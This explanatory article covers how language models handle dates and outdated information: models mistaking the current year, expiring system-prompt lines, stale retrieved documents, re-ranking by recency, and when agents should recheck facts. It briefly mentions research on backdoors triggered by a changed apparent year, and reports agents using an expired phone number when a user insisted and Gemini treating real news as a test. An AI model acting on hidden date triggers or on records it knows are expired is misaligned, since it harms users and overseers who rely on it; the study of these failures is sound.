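Users of Google's developer forum describe models' mistakes about the date interfering with their work. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model attributed the 2025 dates in a user's material to a faulty computer clock. When the user asked about this, its reply included an apology but still placed 3 April 2025 about a year in the future. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a user called raoul describes a similar problem from around January 2026. He gave a model a picture of a log containing a 2026 date, and the model treated the date as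 a bug, tried to fix it, and would not make the changes he had asked for. Another user advised him to state the date in the prompt.

That advice doesn't always work. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, an account from February 2026, describes how Gemini 3 Pro handled questions about recent events with search results and the date in its context. Its reasoning summary called the news "alternate reality or satire" and treated the date, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. The model still answered correctly when asked who led the US Department of War, and its other answers were nearly always reasonable. The main drawback was the time and tokens it used to build hypothetical scenarios. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer reports that the same model edited his nonfiction about 2025 as though it were fiction.

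Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, stated that Donald Trump was president and gave the date of his inauguration. Willison (2026) explains in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the model would otherwise deny that he was president. It had little information about the period and had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, so it treated true reports of his 2024 win as the same false claim. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which has a later cutoff.

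A plausible reason for all this is that text written before a model's cutoff mentions later dates only in forecasts, plans and fiction. A real news report from after the cutoff then looks more like fiction than like the news in the training text. This would fit the tense counts in OLMo 2's data, but none of these accounts tests it.

They are also anecdotes, and people tend to post the strange cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often the error occurs. They show that it persisted into early 2026. None of them covers a model released after Opus 4.6, so it is unclear whether newer models still make the error.

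Training a model to accept any date it reads would create another problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite earlier research in which an attacker could trigger hidden behaviour by changing the apparent year. An operator can reduce that risk by having its own software supply the date in the system prompt and instructing the model not to take the current date from web pages or documents.

The instructions can also prepare the model for news it doesn't recognise. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date. If the model can't search, it should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events. These instructions let the model attribute unfamiliar news to the passage of time.

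### Which parts of a system prompt expire

Willison describes Anthropic as the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. Another edition of Anthropic's *System prompts* says that for current models the company publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The page for Opus 5 contains three texts, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. These texts and the Opus 4.6 prompt show what kinds of statement need updating.

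| Part | What Anthropic's prompts contain | When it becomes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current date | A placeholder that software fills in | When a conversation continues into another day without an update |
| Knowledge cutoff | End of May 2026 | When someone reuses the text for another model |
| Latest models | Claude Fable 5 in July, 5.1 in October, 5.2 in November | At the next release |
| Office-holders | The US president, for Opus 4.6 | When someone else takes office |
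| Events after the cutoff | The suspension of two models in June 2026 and their return on 1 July | When there is a further development |
| Outside services | A replacement for an eating-disorder helpline that has closed | When the replacement closes or moves |
| Prices | None, only the address of the support site | When the address changes |

The list of models shows how quickly such lines expire. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the launch of Claude Fable 5.1 to 1 September. The published July prompt lists Fable 5 among the most recent models, and the next published prompt, which has the newer name, is from 30 October. So for about two months, the latest published prompt listed a superseded model. Anthropic publishes only one version, so other chats may have had a newer prompt. The July prompt also omits products that appear in the October one, such as the sidebar for Google Workspace,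 so a model relying on it would lack information about them.

Words like "new" and "recent" are easier to overlook because they contain no name or number to check. The July prompt describes software that may redirect some questions from Fable 5 to Opus 5 and calls this arrangement "very recent". The same phrase is still in the November text, 15 weeks later, whereas a date would have remained true.

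Anthropic handles the June suspension better. The notice dates each event, states that the model's training data doesn't cover them, and warns that things may have changed since. It directs the model to search if it can and otherwise to refer the user to Anthropic's site. The November prompt uses a similar rule for children's medicines. The model should find the dose on the product's label, and if it can't, it shouldn't give a number from memory. The rule can stay the same when a manufacturer changes the label.

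### The wrong cutoff in GPT-5.4's prompt

Text that the model's maker adds can cause problems even when an operator keeps its own instructions current. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, cited its system prompt as the source, and declined to vouch for later facts. The developer hadn't written that prompt. According to the post, OpenAI adds it to every request, including API requests, and it also contains the current date.

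OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-5.4*, gives the cutoff as 31 August 2025, 14 months later. Someone else in the forum discussion reproduced the error and promised to report it to OpenAI. Another user got news up to June 2025 from the model without web search, which supports the documentation. The discussion doesn't record a fix.

The only evidence of what the hidden prompt contains is the model's output, and the news test showed that models' statements about their own cutoffs are unreliable. GPT-5.4 might have produced the June 2024 date from its training and wrongly attributed it to the prompt. The consistent answers make the developer's explanation more likely, but only OpenAI can confirm it.

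If a model's stated cutoff is too early, the model declines questions it could answer or searches unnecessarily. A stated cutoff that is too late is more dangerous, because the model may answer from old knowledge without checking. A developer can put the documented cutoff date in the application's instructions, then turn search off and ask about a few events from the disputed months to see whether the model now answers.

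### Rewriting a prompt with three expired lines

In this invented example, the railway company's system prompt of 2 March 2026 contains the three lines below, which are still unchanged when Ines returns on Friday 18 September.

| Line in the prompt | What has changed | What Ines asks | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today is Monday 2 March 2026. | It is 18 September. | Which trains run this Saturday? | The assistant looks up 7 March and gives her the winter timetable. |
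| Customers can get a refund until departure. | The company abolished refunds in July. | Can I get my money back if the weather is bad? | The assistant promises a refund that she cannot get. |
| A seat reservation costs €4. | The price rose to €6 in June. | What does it cost to reserve a seat? | The assistant quotes €4. |

Correcting the date would repair only the first answer. Nothing in the other two lines shows how old they are, so the assistant can't tell that they need checking even when it knows what day it is. A better prompt keeps rules that should last apart from facts that may change:

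```
LASTING RULES
- Work out "today" and "this Saturday" from the current date
  at the end of these instructions.
- Look up prices and refund terms with the fares tool before
  stating them.
- If the lookup fails, tell the customer that you could not
  check, and give the address of the fares page.

DATED FACTS
- Since 1 July 2026, tickets have not been refundable.
  Last checked: 1 September 2026. Check again by: 1 October 2026.
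  Responsible: ticketing office.

CURRENT DATE
- {{date, time and time zone, filled in at each request}}
```

The prompt no longer includes the price, because the fares tool can supply it. The refund rule remains as a safeguard, with the date it took effect and the name of the office that must keep it up to date. A small program can scan the dated facts each night and report any that are overdue for a check, even if the model ignores the dates.

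The software fills in the current date at each request because a conversation can last for days. If it filled in the date only at the start, Ines's assistant would still have Thursday's date on Friday. Timestamps on individual messages would also show the assistant when each statement entered the conversation.

The position of the date in the prompt also affects the cost. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI charges $2.50 per million input tokens, but $0.25 per million for those it can reuse from an earlier request. It can typically reuse only the text before the first difference between the two requests, so a clock time at the top of a long prompt would prevent nearly all reuse.

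After the rewrite, the company should test the assistant with questions whose answers depend on the date, such as whether the Thursday fare is still on sale. Asking it what day it is would prove little, because the Stanford models could give a new year without changing their verb tenses.

Coding agents often take standing instructions from a text file stored with the code, and the same kinds of lines go out of date there. For example, the file may list a test command that the team has since replaced. If the old command no longer exists, the agent gets an error and may find the new one. If the old command still runs the old tests, they may pass, and the agent will report that the code works. These lines are easier to keep current than a refund policy, because the team can have its software run every command in the file whenever the code changes. For facts that the project already records elsewhere,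 such as component versions, the team can write down where to look.

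## Giving the model newer documents and getting it to use them

Knowing the date lets the travel assistant work out that its training text is almost eight months old, but it still needs to find out about the new quay, usually through retrieval. Suppose the software finds the ferry company's notice from April, which lists the South Quay. The model's weights still make the North Quay the more likely answer. Researchers call this mismatch between a document and the weights a knowledge conflict.

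The assistant can make two opposite mistakes here. It may keep the answer from its weights when the document is newer and right, or it may drop a right answer for an outdated one in the document. The second mistake could happen if the ferry began carrying bicycles in 2025, early enough for the training text to cover the change, and the search returned a 2023 travel guide that lists the ferry as carrying none.

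### Why "always trust the document" doesn't solve it

Telling the model to always trust the document stops it from rejecting newer, correct documents but also makes it follow outdated ones. The table uses an invented set of 100 questions on which the document conflicts with the model's weights. In 80 cases the document is newer and right, and in the other 20 it is outdated and the weights are right. Each row assumes that the model follows the document a fixed share of the time, regardless of the document's age.

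| Share of cases in which the model follows the document | Old answers kept (of 80) | Right answers dropped (of 20) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 0% | 80 | 0 | 80 |

If $t$ is the share in the first column, the number of errors is $80(1-t)+20t$. This is a straight line, so the best fixed rule is always complete trust or none. Complete trust is better here only because most of the documents are current. In a neglected archive with the proportions reversed, the model would do best to ignore the documents, but would still get 20 questions wrong. To do better, it has to tell current documents from outdated ones.

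Earlier studies differ widely on where models fall on this scale. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several of them. In a 2021 experiment by Longpre and colleagues, who swapped names in a passage, models kept the answer from their weights 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) gave models fluent passages that contradicted what they had learned, and the models followed the passages 96% of the time. In a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues, models given 50 to 100 passages fell back on memorised answers in less than 3.6% of cases. So how readily a model follows contrary text depends on how well written the text is and how much of it there is, neither of which shows whether it is current.

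A model shouldn't always follow the document, either. Sun, Bai and Dredze object in *Task Matters* that most of this research assumes a task should rely on the supplied passage. Some tasks need the model's own knowledge, and a plausible but wrong passage can greatly reduce accuracy on them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a result for GPT-5.2, whose accuracy on such tasks fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context contained a highly plausible contradiction.

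### How often an outdated document overturns a right answer

Most of those experiments used invented contradictions, but *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) used statements that had once been true. It collected 317 reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack is no longer a standard recommendation for patients whose hearts still pump normally. In 2024, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, which for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies.

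They first asked a model each question without any document and kept only the questions it answered correctly. Then they added a short statement of the old recommendation, with its year, and asked again. They counted an answer as poisoned if it no longer matched the current recommendation. The term comes from research on attacks, but nobody had tampered with these recommendations. Another model classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels for 185 of 200 sampled answers.

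On the medical questions, the outdated statement alone overturned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's. Adding an instruction to follow the documentation wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%. An operator could easily write such an instruction to stop a model from repeating outdated answers. But a model that follows it is doing as it was told, so the lower figures are a fairer measure of the model's own judgment.

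With the instruction in place, four open models still lost 66 to 91% of their right answers in medicine and 17 to 35% in software, with law and platform policy mostly in between. Greater size didn't prevent these losses, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 91% of its right answers in medicine while the 8-billion version lost 66%. Without documents, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly, but one outdated statement overturned 74 of its 83 right answers in medicine and 12 of 46 in law.

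When given the up-to-date recommendation instead, the same models corrected 97 to 100% of the medical answers they had previously got wrong. In medicine they followed almost any document, which puts them close to the top row of the table above. But Ahmed and colleagues ran this comparison only with the instruction to follow the documentation. Removing that instruction halves the damage from old documents, but it is unknown how many current documents the models would then ignore.

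### A document's date is not its expiry date

For 50 of the reversals, official sources showed exactly when the old recommendation stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues gave a model the same old document, the same question and the same two possible answers, once with a date when the recommendation still applied and once with a later date, when it no longer did. A model that takes the date into account should choose the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one.

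The table shows the share of old answers at the earlier date minus the share at the later date. A model that ignores the date scores 0, and one that always switches scores 1. For the second and third columns, the prompt also stated when the recommendation stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
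| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only the guideline's publication date and today's date, even the large models hardly changed their answers. This is only partly a failure of reasoning, because an old guideline may still be in force, and a model that hasn't learned of the reversal can't infer it from those dates. Once the prompt included the guideline's end date, the large models switched almost every time. The small models often didn't, although they only had to compare two dates.

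The researchers then looked for the effect inside the two large models, using up to 20 questions on which each model had already switched answers correctly. They took the internal activity at the date in the earlier-dated prompt and copied it into the later-dated prompt. This shifted Llama's preference toward the old answer by 7.82 logits (the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities), which multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2,500. The shift in Qwen was 23.08 logits. Copying the activity at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, changed almost nothing.

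The effect reached the final answer mainly through attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens. The components involved also helped to compare ordinary dates and to decide whether a number was above a threshold. The large models evidently detect expired text through a general ability to compare rather than a special detector, and this ability works once the prompt supplies both things to compare.

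Nobody has used this to fix the problem. Ahmed and colleagues tried shifting Qwen 7B's internal activations towards the current answer, but this recovered at most 2 of 14 medical answers and 1 of 14 legal ones, which was no better than shifts in random directions.

### Recognising an old document without acting on it

Asking the two small models whether a document still applied was not a reliable substitute for an end date. In a separate experiment, Ahmed and colleagues had them label each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen 7B labelled 76 of the 87 outdated recommendations uncertain and only one superseded. Llama 8B labelled all 87 superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones.

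Correctly labelling a recommendation as outdated had little influence on the model's answers. Llama 8B labelled the outdated recommendation as superseded for all 53 questions that it could answer unaided, but it still got 35 of them wrong when instructed to follow the documentation. The label and the answer came from separate prompts, so the model didn't have the label in its context when it answered.

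The network may still contain some of the information needed for such a judgment. *MuLan* (2024) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity and found that this activity carries information about whether a fact can change over time.

### What a search adds

Early research in this area used search engines. *FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that included some about fast-changing facts and some with false premises. It also introduced FreshPrompt, which puts Google results into the model's prompt. FreshPrompt clearly improved the answers, and the number and order of the search results affected how many answers were correct.

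*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 144 questions from FreshQA and two harder successors, InfoDeepSeek and SealQA. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 49 to 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34 to 65%, but Gemma 4 31B's only from 15 to 17%. With search, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 86% of the FreshQA questions but only 55% of those from SealQA, whose writers had revised each question until leading models failed. These models were strong in the spring of 2026, but newer ones have since replaced them.

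To find out why the two best models still failed, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the search had returned the needed pages. They then had the model answer from those pages alone and, if it succeeded, ran it again with the other search results added. Most failures occurred even though the search had returned the needed pages, usually because conflicting pages led the model to get wrong a question it could answer without them.

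In another test with fixed sets of pages, GPT-5.4 mini answered 71% of the questions correctly when given only the right pages. Adding outdated pages lowered this to 65%, and replacing some of those with pages that answered a slightly different question lowered it to 56%. For example, such a page might give a record for the United States when the question asks about the world. These pages were newer than the right ones where possible, so a model that simply picked the latest page would pick the wrong one. But the largest loss was the 29% of questions the model missed even with only the right pages, and better handling of dates can't recover that.

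Outdated pages did more harm in an older test, *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025). *HoH* compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find sentences whose facts had changed, and used them to produce over 96,000 questions with current and outdated evidence. The prompt gave the current date and the time of each page's last change, and told the model to prioritize the newest information. Even so, adding outdated text to current text lowered the scores of models such as Llama 3.1 70B by at least 20%. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which added a point for a right answer and subtracted one for a wrong answer, so each answer that went from right to wrong meant a loss of two points.

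When the search returned only outdated pages, the models in that test did worse than with no pages at all. They gave confident wrong answers based on the old pages, whereas without any pages they tended to express uncertainty. This fits the medical results, in which the model also had an old document but no current one. Newer models seem to do fairly well when given both versions with their dates, so a search that returns the current page along with the old one prevents many of these errors.

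### Why similarity ranks old pages highly

A search often returns far more than a model can use, so software has to rank the results. A common method converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the passages by how similar their lists are to the question's. *Re3* (2025) points out that this method improved how well searches match meaning but ignores time. For example, a page about the ferry from the North Quay and one about the ferry from the South Quay are nearly equally similar to Ines's question.

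Many systems then use a second model, called a re-ranker, to put the best candidates in order. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers with questions such as who is the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur. Each question came with one right passage and 50 wrong ones, all timestamped. Some of the wrong passages were outdated, and others came from the current page but didn't contain the answer.

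The score is the average of 100 divided by the right passage's rank, so a re-ranker that always ranked it second would score 50. The best score was 66 on questions that contained words such as "most recent" and 63, from a different re-ranker, on questions that implied recency only through the present tense. Between 85 and 98% of the passages ranked above the right one were outdated. That share partly reflects how many outdated passages were in the pool, but the timestamps clearly didn't stop the re-rankers from placing them above the right one.

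The simplest correction is a bonus for new documents. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses this formula:

$$\text{score}=0.7\times\text{similarity}+0.3\times 0.5^{\,\text{age in days}/14}$$

The recency bonus halves with every 14 days of a document's age. Suppose a page from 140 days ago has a similarity of 0.90 to Ines's question about the quay, and a two-day-old notice has 0.75. The old page ranks higher on similarity alone. When similarity and the bonus are combined, the notice scores 0.80 and the old page 0.63.

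But the same bonus applies when Ines asks who built the lighthouse. A day-old blog post that barely mentions it, with a similarity of 0.55, scores 0.67 and ranks first, ahead of a thorough older history of the lighthouse with a similarity of 0.90. An and colleagues found that TempRALM, one method with a recency bonus, raised the score of a strong re-ranker from 62 to 78 on facts that change but lowered it from 61 to 40 on facts that don't. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) likewise warns that sorting everything by date can sacrifice relevance, and that a model told to prefer recent statements can still choose the wrong value.

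A bonus also can't help a document that never reaches the re-ranker. The freshness study found that the newest relevant item is often not among the closest matches by similarity, so a system that re-ranks only a few candidates may have already discarded it.

Keeping only the latest version of each document, one of the methods *NuggetIndex* (2026) compares, would avoid the problem but discard older versions that some questions depend on. If a customer asks in September about the refund terms for a ticket she bought in June, the assistant needs the terms that applied in June. *TimelyRAG* (2026) keeps successive versions of laws, company rules and terms of service, and ranks them by how well their dates fit the date in the question.

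All of this depends on correct dates, but many web pages have no date or show the date their layout last changed. When Hu and colleagues swapped the timestamps of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points.

### Agents that find an expired record

An agent can act on an outdated record before anyone reads its answer. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 simulated tasks in which two sources disagreed. In 74 of them, the agent was a personal assistant that had to contact someone whose records included an expired entry and an active one, and the simulated user asked for the expired one. To pass, the agent had to point out the conflict and avoid acting on the old record.

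After human checking, success rates on these tasks ranged from 23% for gpt-oss-120b to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences mean little. In one task, the database marked a phone number as not in use, and some models correctly concluded that it had expired. When the user insisted on the number, GPT-5.1 and others used it anyway.

Users also easily misled the models about facts that don't change. In one example from another group of tasks, the user asked for the import tariff on sushi, believing that sushi comes from Korea, and most agents calculated the tariff for Korea. Gemini 3 Flash, which did best on expired contacts, passed only 7% of that group, so a good result with one kind of conflict doesn't carry over to another. Lyu and colleagues recommend that software, rather than the model, enforce the most important checks. For example, a phone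 system can block calls to any number marked as out of use, however often the user insists.

### Choosing among the remedies

The table shows what each remedy achieved. The first four rows come from Ahmed and colleagues, the next two from An and colleagues and the last from Hu and colleagues. The three groups use different measures, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared between them.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
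|---|---|---|
| Show the document's date and the current date | Large models adapted to the change in 12 to 14% of cases | A date doesn't reveal when a rule ended |
| State when the document stopped applying | Large models adapted in 94 to 100% of cases, small ones in 18 to 42% | Somebody has to record it |
| Drop the instruction to follow the documents | 30 to 37% of right medical answers overturned, down from 66 to 75% | Unknown effect on the use of current documents |
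| Rank by similarity and year together | Poisoning down by 5 to 10 points | Still 53 to 61% afterwards |
| Add a fixed bonus for new documents | Ranking score on changing facts up from 62 to 78 | Down from 61 to 40 on stable facts |
| Give the re-ranker a tuned instruction | Up from 62 to 78 on changing facts | No loss on stable facts |
| Have a model filter the pages first | Between 3.5 points worse and 4.5 points better with outdated or off-target pages | An extra step for each question |

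Ranking by year achieved little even with accurate dates, probably because the method scaled each document's year against the whole collection. If the documents span 30 years, being three years newer adds only 0.05 to the score, which a small difference in wording can outweigh. When the dates were wrong, the method never selected the current document. With no dates, it reduced poisoning by 1 to 4 points in three of four comparisons and increased it slightly in the other.

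Including a date in the prompt helps more when the newer fact is already in the model's weights. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied cases in which four models gave an outdated answer even though researchers could elicit the newer one. Starting the prompt with a date produced the newer answer in 61 to 81% of these cases. Such cases are hard to identify beforehand, since the study's detector did hardly better than chance. The evolveQA paper found little benefit from giving the current date, but it didn't limit its count to facts the model had shown it knew.

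Software could check whether a fact can change, then apply the recency bonus to the quay question but not the lighthouse question. If every question were sorted correctly, the system would reach 78 on changing facts, as it did with the bonus, and keep its original 61 on stable ones. The tuned instruction reached the same two figures in a single step, so it is the better first choice when the re-ranker accepts instructions. If a separate sorting step is necessary, the software should act on the result directly, because Llama 8B often followed recommendations that it had labelled superseded in a separate prompt.

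The railway company controls its own documents, so it can use the strongest remedy in the table. When the ferry company's notice arrives in April, staff can add a line to the old page: "The ferry left from the North Quay until 13 April 2026; see the notice on the South Quay." The page stays available for questions about past journeys, and if a search finds only this page, the assistant still gets the end date and a reference to the newer notice.

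## Deciding when old information must be checked again

The railway company can put an end date on the old quay page because it knows about the move. Usually the assistant has no such date. It fetched Saturday's timetable on Thursday, and when Ines returns on Friday, nothing in the timetable shows whether it is still correct. Fetching it again before every reply would make Ines wait and cost the company money, and the times would mostly be the same. If the assistant never fetches it again, she misses the 09:25. How often to check depends on how fast the information changes, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much time and money a check takes.

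### The chance that a fact still holds

Suppose a fact changes at random, at an average rate of λ times a day. Divide the time τ since the last check into $n$ short intervals. The chance of a change in each is about $\lambda\tau/n$, so the chance that the fact survives all of them is $(1-\lambda\tau/n)^n$. As the intervals become shorter, this approaches a simple formula:

$$P(\text{still true after }\tau)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\left(1-\frac{\lambda\tau}{n}\right)^{n}=e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

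For a fact that changes every 30 days on average, λ is 1/30 per day. The probability that the fact is still true is $e^{-7/30}$, or 79%, after 7 days and 37% after 30 days. It falls to 50% after 21 days, well before the average time to a change.

A plan that relies on several facts goes out of date sooner than a plan that relies on one. If the facts change independently, the probability that they all still hold is the product of their individual probabilities, so their rates of change add up. If five facts each change every 30 days on average, one of them changes every 6 days on average, and the chance that all five still hold after a week is 31%.

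### When a check is worth its cost

Let $L$ be the loss from acting on stale information and $c$ the cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss is the chance of staleness times $L$. Checking is worthwhile when this exceeds $c$:

$$\left(1-e^{-\lambda\tau}\right)L>c$$

Solving for τ gives the age at which the information needs checking again:

$$\tau^{*}=-\frac{\ln(1-c/L)}{\lambda}$$

If a check costs 5% of the loss from using an outdated fact, a fact that changes every 30 days needs checking after about 1.5 days. The table gives the result for other facts and costs.

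| Average time between changes | Check costs 1% of the loss | Check costs 5% | Check costs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14 minutes | 74 minutes | 17 hours |
| 30 days | 7 hours | 1.5 days | 21 days |
| 5 years | 18 days | 94 days | 3.5 years |

For Ines's timetable, the ratio is much smaller. Say a lookup costs one cent, a missed ferry costs her €100, and the timetable changes every 30 days. By Friday, the day-old copy has a 3.3% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss from relying on it is €3.28. Under the rule, the assistant would check again after about four minutes.

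The formula assumes that the check gives the correct answer and prevents the whole loss. But a check can't rule out a later change, such as Saturday's storm. The formula also counts only a single use. One lookup may serve hundreds of customers, which lowers the cost per customer.

The loss from acting on outdated information depends on what the agent is about to do, so the information's age alone doesn't determine whether to check it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) gives the example of an agent about to ship something to an address in its memory. If confirming the address is more trouble than a wrong delivery would be, the agent should ship without confirming. If a wrong delivery would be worse, it should confirm the address first, and decline to ship if it can't.

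The same paper applies Ronald Howard's 1966 principle that information has no value if it can't change the decision. If the assistant would book the same train whichever platform it leaves from, it has no reason to look up the platform before booking, even if the platform has probably changed.

### Where a constant rate goes wrong

The formula assumes that a change is equally likely every day, but some changes happen on a known date. The cheap fare is on sale until midnight on Thursday, so the assistant should compare the current time with that deadline and ignore the rate. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, mention the host of the last Summer Olympics, a fact that lasts four years. A constant rate of one change in four years gives a 22% chance of a change in any single year. The actual chance is practically zero for most of the period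 and close to one when the next Games are held.

Other facts change in bursts. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) gives the example of the country leading the Olympic medal table, which can change often during the Games and not at all between them. The paper calls such questions non-stationary because the rate of change itself varies. An assistant that used the average rate over four years would check far too rarely during the Games and needlessly afterwards. For train times, the software could use one rate for ordinary days and a higher one during a storm warning.

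A fact can also become false and then true again. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, a paper on agents with a limited number of checks, use a formula that allows for this. If a true statement becomes false at rate λ and a false one becomes true again at rate μ, the chance that it is false a time τ after a check that found it true is:

$$q(\tau)=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\left(1-e^{-(\lambda+\mu)\tau}\right)$$

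When μ is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula. Suppose the ferry stops every 30 days on average and resumes after a day. The chance that "the ferry is running" is false then never exceeds 1 in 31, or 3.2%, even if the last check was months ago. If a check costs 5% of the loss, the information never gets old enough to justify one, whereas under the earlier formula a check would be due after a day and a half.

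### Whether models can estimate the rate

The company can use its own records to estimate how often some information changes. If a timetable changed four times in 120 days, it changes every 30 days on average. But customers ask about many things the company has no such records for, and a model would have to estimate how often those change.

Zhang and Choi turned each fact into a statement, added "lasting" and two blanks, and trained a small language model to fill the blanks with a duration. Most of the useful training examples came from dated entries in Wikidata, a public database. They tested the model on 322 questions from real web searches, 157 of which had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. Its estimates were within three years of the true duration for 65% of the facts, compared with 11% for a method that always guessed the average. Estimates this rough are of little use for timetables,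 but they can separate facts that change every few years, such as who holds an office, from facts that rarely change, such as those about mountains.

They used the estimates to correct the confidence of question-answering systems trained on data from 2018:

$$\text{new confidence}=\text{old confidence}\times P(\text{the fact lasts at least as long as the gap})$$

For the T5 language model, the separate estimates reduced the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 0.27 to 0.13. Lowering every confidence score by the same amount reduced it to 0.18, so lower overall confidence explains only part of the improvement.

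The same method can decide when to search. Zhang and Choi had T5 answer from its weights unless the fact had at least a 50% chance of having changed. Otherwise, a second system searched a newer copy of Wikipedia. The combination used search on 46% of the questions and answered 20.5% correctly, compared with 19.6% when the second system searched for every question. That difference is about three questions, so the benefit was fewer searches. GPT-4, which they tested for comparison, declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not.

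These systems are now old, and a duration in years is too coarse for many tasks. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) distinguishes answers that never change, those that change over several years and those that change within a year. Piryani and colleagues use 12 classes, from "within an hour" to "never". Their dataset, RecencyQA, has 4,031 questions. They label 2,910 of these stationary and 1,121 non-stationary.

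Six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters were tested. Given only the question, they chose the right class in 29 to 40% of cases, or 60 to 76% if neighbouring classes also count as right. Gemma 3 27B did best when given a few worked examples in the prompt, choosing the right class in 52% of cases and coming within one class in 79%.

The correct classes are uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each question 13 times, and the dataset uses the most frequent label as the correct answer. The majority label from human annotators matched the dataset's on 76% of a sample of 240 questions. So a model that disagrees with the answer key may sometimes give the better estimate.

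Putting a fact in a slightly wrong class can still make the recheck much too late, because the recheck time is proportional to the average time between changes. Suppose a model puts a fact that changes every month in the class "within a few months", which the software takes as 90 days. If a check is worth making once the chance of staleness reaches 5%, the software would wait 4.6 days instead of 1.5, and by then the chance of staleness would be 14%.

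Models had more trouble when the rate itself changed. For each non-stationary question, Piryani and colleagues described two sets of circumstances that called for different classes. Given the worked examples, Gemma 3 27B chose the right class for 47% of the first descriptions and 45% of the second, but it was right on both for only 14.8% of questions. If the two results were independent, it would have been right on both for 21%. This suggests that the model often kept the same estimate when the circumstances changed.

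That test probably includes some questions that don't belong in it, because the researchers classed a question as non-stationary whenever Llama's 13 labels for it differed, even if three other models had labeled its rate stable. The differences may only reflect Llama's uncertainty. The study also has no results for the leading models of 2026, so it doesn't show how well they estimate rates.

### Whether agents check when people would

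An agent also has to act on its estimate. Cheng and colleagues studied temporal blindness, the failure to account for the time between messages, by comparing agents' decisions to use a tool again with people's preferences. Their dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. In each, a tool has already returned information, and the user then asks a question that the old result could answer. They made three versions of every conversation, which differ only in the time before the last question.

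| Scenarios | Number | Short gap, on average | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, such as airline baggage rules | 29 | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Medium, such as hotel rooms | 25 | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast, such as stock market orders | 22 | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged each of the 5,592 versions. They voted for calling a tool or answering directly, and could mark their choice as uncertain. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions with a clear result: people preferred a tool call in 1,112 and a direct answer in 1,904. The test therefore leaves out the 46% of versions on which people were unsure or divided.

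The score gives equal weight to both kinds of case:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{tool calls where people wanted one}}{1112}+\frac{\text{direct answers where people wanted one}}{1904}\right)$$

An agent that never calls a tool makes the same choice as people in 63% of the cases, but it gets half the maximum score on this measure, the same as an agent that always calls a tool or one that decides by tossing a coin.

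The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model reached 65% with a timestamp on every message. The timestamps made most models call tools more often, even when people wanted a direct answer. Stating the elapsed time outright, as in "2 minutes passed", helped only a few models, and by no more than 4 points, so subtracting timestamps wasn't the main difficulty.

The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar. They may have been using the number of messages as a rough measure of elapsed time. An agent that does this would check again after a quick exchange of 15 messages but might rely on an old result when the user returns after a week with a single question.

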